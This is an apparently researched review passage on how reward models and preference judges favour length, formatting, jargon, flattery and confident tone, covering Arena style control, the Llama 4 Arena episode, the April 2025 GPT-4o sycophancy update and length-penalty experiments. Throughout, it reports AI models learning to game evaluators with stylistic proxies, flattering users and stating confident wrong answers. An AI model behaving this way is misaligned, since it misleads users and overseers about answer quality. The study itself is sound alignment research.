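Measured in percentage points, 68 to 84 percent of the gain remains against the matched baselines. But these baselines are often shorter and easier to beat, so all the models have higher win rates against them, and the same improvement adds more points to a win rate of 8 percent than to one of 4 percent. Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a win rate $p$, largely avoid this problem because they correspond to reward gaps in the Bradley-Terry model. In log-odds, between half and two thirds of the gain remains.

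Even this may overstate DPO's improvement, because the length ranges are wide. An answer that grows from 210 to 300 words is still compared with a baseline answer from the 200–400 word range, where baseline answers average 355 words, so it can benefit from being closer to the baseline's length. However, length does not seem to explain most of the improvement on TÜLU 2. This is a better result for DPO than the Zephyr experiment, where most of the gain from training on uncorrected labels disappeared after adjustment.

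### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to users' votes. In August 2024, its operators at the research group LMSYS added terms for style. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k=\text{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

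where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths and $f_k$ is one of four features: the number of tokens, headings, list elements or pieces of bold text. Each feature has its own coefficient $\gamma_k$. Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 before normalization, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

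Arena uses the same length coefficient for every model, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. This makes truncation a less effective way to cheat, because one developer's answers have little influence on a coefficient estimated from everyone's votes. But it also means the adjustment is the same whether a model's extra length consists of useful steps or padding.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer should beat an otherwise equal answer about 56 percent of the time. An answer that is one standard deviation higher in its use of lists should win just under 51 percent of the time.

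These coefficients don't fully separate the effect of length from that of formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. The next table shows how four models' overall ranks changed under each version of the adjustment.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
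|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Adjusting for both length and formatting ranked Claude 3 Opus four places higher and GPT-4o mini three places lower than adjusting for length alone, although LMSYS describes the effects of formatting as second-order. A small coefficient can change the ranking when models with similar scores format their answers very differently. On difficult prompts, GPT-4o mini also fell from 4th to 11th after adjustment, and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th.

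Arena still uses style control in 2026. Its *FAQ* describes style control as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analysed votes up to July 2025, found that the style coefficients for text had changed little over time.

The same adjustment may not suit every task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard returned to unadjusted rankings by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes collected during users' ordinary conversations. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models had when earlier turns came from the same company's models.

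In June 2026, Arena opened an agent leaderboard that uses signals other than votes from users' sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. These signals may depend less on how an answer reads, although a user can also download a file because it looks good.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, based on votes from users of the company's chat application. Length was still strongly associated with votes on models released in 2025. Answers won 20 percent of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals and 67 percent when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

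### The Llama 4 entry on Arena

An experimental chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, "optimized for conversationality", is a prominent example of a model tuned to voters' taste. When Meta announced Maverick in April 2025, it cited this version's Arena score of 1417, which heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* placed above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model Meta released was a different version.

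Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, changed their rules and added the released version of Maverick to the leaderboard. According to The Decoder, testers had also noticed that Maverick performed very differently on other platforms than on Arena.

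These differences suggest that a developer can gain votes by optimizing for voters' taste, but they don't show how much of the gain came from style. The two versions may have differed in other ways, and some of what voters liked may have been real improvements to conversation.

The episode also showed a limit of style control, which adjusted for length and formatting but not tone. Arena later tested a version that also adjusted for emoji count and for tone, which Gemini 2.0 Flash rated. In this version, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose. Answers with a very positive tone had won 64 percent of comparisons with neutral ones.

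The experimental model continued to do well in the unadjusted votes. A sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, based on votes from April to July 2025, puts it ninth, about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training a model on those votes without correcting them would have rewarded the same style.

### How far to trust an adjusted score

Length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts scores with a regression, which is least reliable when a model's answers are nearly all much longer than the baseline's. The tanh function is then close to 1 for almost every answer, so the length term hardly varies and the regression has little information for separating the effect of quality from the effect of length.

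Hu and colleagues, for example, also scored each of their baseline sets against AlpacaEval's original baseline, whose answers average 364 words. GPT-4's answers of 600 to 800 words had a raw win rate of 71.2 percent and an adjusted rate of 54.3 percent. For answers of 800 to 1,000 words, the raw rate was only 4 points lower, at 67.0 percent, but the adjusted rate was 18 points lower, at 36.2 percent. The longest answers may well have been worse. But since tanh had already levelled off, a small drop in the raw rate should have produced a similarly small drop in the adjusted rate. Most of the difference probably comes from an unstable estimate of the length coefficient.

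The adjustment can also remove credit for useful content. People preferred GPT-4's detailed, relevant and logical answers to baselines of similar length in 58.9 percent of comparisons, yet the answers' length-controlled win rate was 49.4 percent, about the same as for ordinary answers. LMSYS acknowledges a related problem with style control. A worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression may then attribute the improvement to length.

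Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the extra thinking improved its answers, the adjustment penalized it for the time this took. People are unlikely to enjoy waiting, so their preference for slow answers illustrates that a style coefficient measures an association, not necessarily a cause.

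Randomized experiments that changed only an answer's length or formatting would give better evidence than regression on existing votes, and LMSYS planned to run some.

Even with a perfect correction for length, a model can still gain from anything the regression omits. In 2024, researchers obtained high length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval by submitting the same output for every instruction. *Style Outweighs Substance*, published in 2025, found that the preferences of model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. An adjusted win rate can therefore roughly rule out one explanation for a model's success, but it can't confirm that the model has become more accurate or safer.

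AlpacaEval is now of little use for comparing the strongest models. Its judge and baseline both date from 2023, and Dubois and colleagues describe its instructions as relatively simple. Even SimPO's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had an adjusted win rate of 72 percent in 2024. Much stronger models would win nearly all their comparisons, so their scores would be hard to tell apart, and a judge from 2023 may miss differences between their answers.

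The benchmark is still useful for comparing versions of one small model before and after training, especially when researchers report both win rates and average response length. In the 2026 Qwen3-4B experiment, for example, the Arena-Hard score alone would have looked like a clear improvement, but the length-controlled score fell.

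## Formatting, confidence and other features that win approval

Raters may also favour bold text, lists, flattery or a confident tone. A policy can learn to produce these stylistic proxies, which can win approval whether or not they improve the answer.

### The edited-pair test

To test whether a judge favours a feature, researchers can remove the feature from an answer and ask the judge to compare the two versions. If nothing else differs, an unbiased judge should choose each version half the time. Zhang and colleagues did this with 200 pairs for each of six features, using answers that seven open models wrote to prompts from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often four judges preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are".

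| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six features, but it often called a tie. It chose the bold version in 80 percent of pairs and the plain one in 1 percent. With lists, it chose the list in 44.5 percent of pairs and called a tie in 53 percent. If each tie counts as half a win, the list's win rate is 71 percent, a little below the headline figure.

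The other three judges are reward models, which rarely tie because even a tiny difference in score counts as a win. ArmoRM's 98 percent therefore shows that it consistently prefers bold text, but not how strongly. As with length, a policy can exploit even a small preference if it is consistent.

The test is fairest for bold text, because removing the bold changes only the appearance. Removing a link also removes information, so a judge might have good reason to prefer the version with the link.

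Formatting can also reverse a judgment between different answers. In one example, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the second. When the researchers added bold text to the first, GPT-4 preferred it instead. They give only a couple of such examples, so we don't know how often this happens.

Nobody showed the edited pairs to people, so the evidence on human preferences comes from votes on unedited pairs, whose answers also differ in content. In the published version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues counted how many preferred and rejected answers contained each feature.

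| Feature | LMSYS Arena, judged by people | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.6% preferred, 4.5% rejected | 42.8%, 16.8% | 3.2%, 2.6% |
| Lists | 38.8%, 31.7% | 61.7%, 50.0% | 34.5%, 27.9% |
| Emojis | 0.73%, 0.62% | 1.99%, 1.40% | 1.08%, 1.00% |
| Links | 1.20%, 1.08% | 1.58%, 1.32% | 3.17%, 2.32% |

They conclude that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. The evidence on emojis is weak, because about 364 preferred answers in the human votes contained emojis, compared with 309 rejected ones, a larger relative gap than in UltraFeedback. The conclusion is better supported for links, where the relative gap is smaller in the human votes than in either GPT-4 dataset.

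### How a few hundred pairs create a preference

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a reward model can learn to favour formatting from very little data. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair in which an answer contained the feature under study. They then added a few edited pairs that marked the formatted version as the winner, and trained reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each figure below comes from a separate reward model.

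| Pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.14 percent is only about 100 pairs and 0.70 percent about 500.

A simple model shows why so few pairs are enough. Suppose that the reward is $r = q + wf$, where $q$ is everything else about the answer, $f$ is 1 if it contains a list and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the bonus for lists. Under the usual reward-model loss, each pair pushes $w$ upwards by an amount proportional to

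$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,(f_w-f_l)$$

where $\Delta$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, and $f_w$ and $f_l$ are the values of $f$ for the winner and loser. If neither answer contains a list, the push is zero. The tens of thousands of ordinary pairs therefore do nothing to hold the bonus down, while every added pair raises it. The two versions in an added pair also have the same $q$, so the model can't explain the label in any other way.

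Ordinary preference datasets give a less clear signal, because formatted answers also differ in content and sometimes lose. The researchers also made the test pairs in the same way as the added training pairs, so the test suited these reward models. Still, the experiment shows that filtering has to be nearly perfect if the remaining data contain no other evidence about the feature. The reward model slightly favoured bold text even when its training data contained none, perhaps because of what Llama had already learned.

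### Formatting after DPO and PPO

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models for training. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair for DPO. The starting model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO increased both with all four reward models tested, including the one trained only on the filtered data.

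Best-of-n sampling had a similar effect without further training. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected answers containing bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent as the number of samples grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent.

The researchers compared offline DPO, online DPO and PPO, starting from a version of Llama-3-8B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and almost never used bold text. All three methods used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts in one round. Online DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, with new answers from the latest policy in each round. PPO made one pass through the data.

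| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Online DPO and PPO produced far more bold text than offline DPO. The researchers attribute the difference to the new answers that online methods generate during training. After one round, online DPO used about as much formatting as offline DPO after training on three times as many prompts, which suggests that new answers mattered more than the amount of data. But for lists, PPO exceeded offline DPO by only 2 points.

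The settings also differed. The KL coefficient was 0.1 for DPO and initially 0.01 for PPO, and online DPO replaced its reference model after every round. The policies may therefore have moved different distances from the starting model, which could explain part of the difference in formatting.

Two public models were trained from the same starting point with other reward models, which had learned from more preference data and without the deliberately added pairs. The model trained with online DPO used bold text in 41.5 percent of answers and lists in 48.7 percent, while the one trained with PPO used bold text in 7.9 percent and lists in 57.4 percent. So formatting can increase without planted bias, and the reward model probably has a large influence on which kind increases.

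The length-controlled win rate rose along with the formatting. The regression used to calculate it doesn't adjust for bold text or lists, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favours both. Some of the gain could therefore come from formatting, though the mathematics scores suggest that DPO did more than change how answers look. PPO's mathematics score fell while its win rate nearly tripled.

### Correcting some biases while another grows

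OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on data designed to remove several biases, including one towards length. Its preference for bold text was weaker than FsfairX's (77.5 percent versus 95.5), but its preference for lists was stronger (84 percent versus 68.5).

A rise of 15.5 points on 200 test pairs is unlikely to be chance. We would expect such a rise if optimization moved from a corrected feature, length, to an uncorrected one, lists. Once length predicts the label less well, a reward model may rely more on lists, which also tend to appear in winning answers.

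But the comparison can't show that the correction caused the rise. The new training data may simply have contained more lists in its preferred answers. Fine-tuning also changed other preferences. FsfairX slightly favoured affirmative openings, while OffsetBias clearly disfavoured them. A better test would be to fine-tune a second copy of FsfairX on similar data without the corrections, then compare it with OffsetBias. Policies would also have to be trained on both, because changing a reward model's preferences may not change what a policy writes.

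Zhang and colleagues' own correction uses a reward model that, like ODIN, has one head for quality and another for the unwanted feature, in this case the number of bold words or list items. Bold text is rare, so many training batches contain none and provide no useful correlation. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs that contained the feature and skipped the correction in batches without it. Correcting for bold text without this grouping lowered accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions from 98.3 to 84.2 percent. With grouping, accuracy was 98.0 percent.

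Correcting for both features reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0 to 50.5 percent and for lists from 92.5 to 53.0 percent, with little loss of accuracy. Deleting every pair with formatting also removed the preferences, but it discarded 57 percent of the data and lowered accuracy on difficult chat questions from 71.4 to 64.4 percent.

These results show that a reward model can lose its preferences for two features at once. When the researchers corrected for only one feature, they reported only the preference for that feature, so the experiment doesn't show whether correcting for bold text alone strengthens the preference for lists.

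### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

A judge that departs from a 50-50 split between lists and paragraphs isn't necessarily wrong, because readers may find a list easier to use. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models' choices with people's for length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, using 100 pairs for each feature and three human judgments per pair.

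GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by replacing "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". It then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting.

They tested four reward models and three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The features differed a great deal:

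- **Structure.** The models chose the list 89.5 percent of the time. The reward models did so about as often as people did, and disagreed with them in only about 15 percent of pairs.
- **Jargon and vagueness.** The reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than tossing a coin. They chose jargon and vague claims much more often than people did.
- **Flattery.** Model judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

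The results for structure and flattery show why the human comparison is useful. By a 50-50 standard, the reward models' preference for lists would count as a severe bias, although people shared it. The models favoured flattery about as often as people did overall, but often in different cases, and they disagreed with people in 40.6 percent of individual pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of this preference in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. As with length, a slight imbalance in the labels may have become a much stronger preference in the reward model. But the researchers didn't rebalance the data and retrain, so the evidence is only correlational.

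Researchers tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs of answers. They chose training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness or jargon, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. After this training, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

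For structure, however, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, and for flattery it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, which seems right. The answer with the feature is rejected in every new pair, so the reward model learns to score lists lower even where people want them.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Evidence that a confident tone wins approval is more limited. GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with affirmative openings, and the Stanford study found that reward models give lower scores to answers that begin by admitting uncertainty. Neither experiment trained a policy to see whether it became more assertive.

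In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied trained models, but they measured confidence by probability rather than wording. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave its tokens was at least 0.95. The table shows how Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B, answered 22,267 factual questions at successive stages of its training. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of confident answers that were wrong.

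| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose from 63 to 852, and high confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that human preferences for assertive answers contribute to this, but their results don't strongly support that explanation. Confident errors quadrupled during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference comparisons, and rose again in the last stage, where a program checked the answers.

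They also argue that the DPO loss keeps rewarding a larger gap between the preferred and rejected responses, with no natural stopping point. This pushes probabilities towards certainty even when the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. SimPO's loss has no stopping point either, despite its fixed margin.

The paper compares DPO and SimPO directly by training Mistral-7B-Instruct for one pass through 3,000 pairs. Confident errors rose from 1,615 before training to 1,641 after DPO and 1,687 after SimPO, while accuracy fell from 47.8 percent to 47.1 and 45.4 percent, respectively. The difference between the methods is too small to support a general ranking, especially since the paper reports 1,630 confident errors for DPO in another test with the same settings. Longer training had a larger effect. After eight passes with DPO, the model made 2,409 confident errors and its accuracy fell to 43.8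 percent.

These experiments show that post-training can make a model's probabilities less trustworthy. They do not show that models learn a confident tone because raters reward it, since a model can assign a high probability to a tentative sentence or a low one to a bold claim.

### The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

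OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also names changes to memory as a possible factor.

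A small example, with invented numbers, shows how a new signal can reverse what training encourages. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering answer 0.2 less than a frank one, while user ratings give it 0.5 more. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the combined difference is

$$0.8\times(-0.2)+0.2\times 0.5=-0.06$$

and training discourages flattery. If its share falls to 60 percent, the difference becomes $+0.08$ and training encourages flattery, although neither signal has changed.

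Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

User approval entered the process twice, first as a reward and then as a test. If users tend to reward agreement, a test based on their approval can't detect that training has exploited this tendency. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That explanation fits a feature that pleases people in the moment but serves them badly later.

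This is the clearest case of a deployed model learning a stylistic proxy other than length, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the new signal. The company describes adding a reward, not removing an advantage for length, so this is not a case of correcting one bias and strengthening another.

### Text that is dense instead of long

Text from more recent models can be hard to read for a reason that is almost the opposite of padding. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They collected 980 essays, plus 120 chats and 45 coding sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user.

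They counted constructions that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. These included rare word combinations, strings of three or more nouns, and related words placed far apart in a sentence. They also included nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), inanimate subjects paired with verbs that normally take a living subject, and clauses that omit an optional "that" ("the job you hate").

The researchers compared the models' text with film subtitles, Stack Exchange posts and highly graded student essays. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used rare word combinations, and inanimate subjects with such verbs, more often than people did. Most also linked words across longer distances, used more strings of nouns and, in conversation, left "that" out of more clauses.

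As a second comparison, they translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves its meaning but changes its wording. Most of the difficult constructions became less common, so the models could have expressed the same content more simply. However, translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in human writing too, so the comparison with human text is better evidence of a problem specific to the models. That comparison is still rough for chat, because film dialogue serves a different purpose from answering questions.

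Clark and colleagues attribute the dense text to recent training, which rewards correct answers in mathematics and code, often with limited space, and does little to reward clarity. They point out that human feedback has tended to reward longer answers, so the pressure for dense text more plausibly comes from checkable rewards than from raters. In Olmo, a family of open models, the constructions became more common from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model, which fits this account.

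They also tested the mechanism in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used GRPO to train it to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, and penalized longer outputs. The model could express each event correctly in two ways, one of which was usually a few tokens shorter.

With a length penalty and no KL penalty, the model used the shorter form more than 98 percent of the time in the trained constructions, where "that" is optional. It also left out "that" in constructions not seen in training. Of four unrelated constructions tested, only possessives shifted towards the shorter form, and only without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the preference for short forms in the trained constructions grew more gradually.

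A length penalty can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for dense writing. But leaving out "that" in simple sentences is very different from the style of a frontier model. Clark and colleagues could not study frontier models during training, and the experiment doesn't show that a length penalty caused the constructions they found in those models.

They also did not measure how long people took to read the text or how well they understood it. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) also relies on predictions, estimating that people need more time per word to read text by language models than human text. Longer words had the strongest association with the predicted extra time. That study found the models' words easier to predict from context, whereas Clark and colleagues found more rare word combinations. The two results may be compatible, because an uncommon word can still be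 predictable where it appears.

A newer model's writing isn't always harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, though the difference was clear in only eight of them.

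## What changes when training penalizes length

OffsetBias, the reward model corrected for length, preferred lists more strongly than the model it came from, but that comparison included no trained policies. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar shift during reinforcement learning. The title is their term for what happens when correcting one bias moves optimization onto another feature that the reward still favours. In their main experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers, but the model also stated slightly more confidence in them and got many more of them wrong.

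### The GRPO experiment

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a finished chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the answers, and a penalty lowered the score of long ones:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\ell}{100}$$

The length penalty depends on $\ell$, the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$, the penalty strength, which was set to 0, 4 or 8. At $\lambda=8$, an answer that is 50 tokens longer has to score 4 points higher to make up for the penalty. Four models with different random seeds were trained at each strength, with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

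The researchers then gave each model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model had to answer each question and give the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with the official ones. The researchers also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where the model only picks a letter. To measure sycophancy, they pushed back on the model's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

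AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the four seeds, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

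| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
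| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The three groups of runs differed only in $\lambda$, and training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline on TriviaQA. The size of the decline is uncertain. At $\lambda=8$, the interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so some seeds probably lost far more accuracy than others.

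There was also little length exploitation to correct. Ordinary GRPO had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps because of the 256-token limit. The weaker penalty ($\lambda=4$) brought the average back to about its starting length, and no other measure changed clearly. The stronger penalty ($\lambda=8$) caused clear harm, but it also pushed answers 22 tokens below the starting length. The experiment is therefore better evidence about shortening answers below their starting length than about reversing the growth caused by training. Lamparth and colleagues instead think $\lambda=4$ has intermediate effects that are too small to detect with four seeds. They may be right, since confidence and accuracy both moved slightly in the same direction as at $\lambda=8$.

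### Whether optimization moved to confidence

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy dropped hedges, which use tokens and which reward models tend to score lower. The reward model in their experiment was one of the five that *One Bias After Another* tested. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with an admission of uncertainty. So this reward model favoured confidence, and a length penalty would further encourage the policy to drop hedges.

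But the model became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell and its stated confidence didn't fall with it. The gap between average stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy. A preference for confident wording doesn't explain the drop in accuracy very well, because a model can stop saying that it is unsure without forgetting the answer.

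Several other explanations are possible:

- **Brevity itself.** Shorter answers could leave less room to work out a solution. This seems unlikely to matter much on TriviaQA, where the answer is usually a name or a short phrase, unless the unpenalized models wrote out some reasoning first.
- **Refusals or malformed replies.** The stable MMLU scores suggest that the model kept its knowledge, but picking a letter wouldn't reveal a problem with how it words an answer. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure refusals. They consider them an unlikely cause, partly because the grader compares answers with the official ones, but a refusal would fail that comparison too.
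- **A weaker signal from the reward model.** Because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, a strong penalty leaves the reward model less influence. If the penalty varies twice as much as the score and is unrelated to it, the combined reward has a correlation of only 0.45 with the score. But training without a penalty didn't improve TriviaQA accuracy, so losing the reward model's guidance shouldn't by itself push accuracy below its starting level.
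- **Some other feature.** Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who compared rewrites of equal length. The model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong model judge disliked, including invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. A policy that learned to invent details could plausibly become less accurate.

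The researchers also measured confidence indirectly. They used stated probabilities on trivia questions, although the reward model had scored ordinary chat answers during training. They didn't check whether the policy's chat answers contained fewer hedges.

A better experiment would train policies with the original reward model and with a version that no longer penalizes hedges, each with and without the length penalty. If the length penalty raises confidence only with the original reward model, that model's preference for confidence is responsible. If it raises confidence with both, the penalty is probably removing hedges because they take up tokens.

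Two smaller experiments would help explain the lower accuracy. Training with the length penalty and no reward model would show how much accuracy falls when brevity is the only goal. Asking the model trained without the penalty for shorter answers would show the effect of brevity without further training.

Lamparth and colleagues propose regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence, comparing answers to the same prompt and controlling for length. This could confirm that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that state more confidence, but not that this scoring changed the policy.

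### An example with two correlated features

A small calculation shows how a length correction can raise confidence even though the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose that the reward is $w_1$ times length plus $w_2$ times confidence. In the starting model's answers, both features are normally distributed with variance 1, and $\rho$ is their correlation. By the formula behind DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty then keeps the same spread, and only the two averages move:

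$$\text{shift in length}=\frac{w_1+\rho\,w_2}{\beta},\qquad \text{shift in confidence}=\frac{w_2+\rho\,w_1}{\beta}$$

The table uses $\beta=1$ and a weight of 1 on confidence throughout. Only the weight on length changes.

| Correlation | Weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
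| +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When longer answers tend to be less confident, rewarding length holds confidence down. Removing that reward raises the shift in confidence from 0.5 to 1, and turning it into a penalty raises the shift to 1.5. When longer answers tend to be more confident, removing the reward lowers the shift from 1.5 to 1, so correcting the length bias also reduces the confidence bias.

Whether a length correction makes another bias worse therefore depends on how the two features are correlated in the starting model's answers. The weight on confidence never changes in this example, so "optimization pressure" doesn't literally move anywhere.

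The GRPO results roughly fit these formulas. Each increase in $\lambda$ cut 16 to 18 tokens and raised confidence by 0.02, which is close to the straight line the example predicts. However, many other explanations would fit three points equally well.

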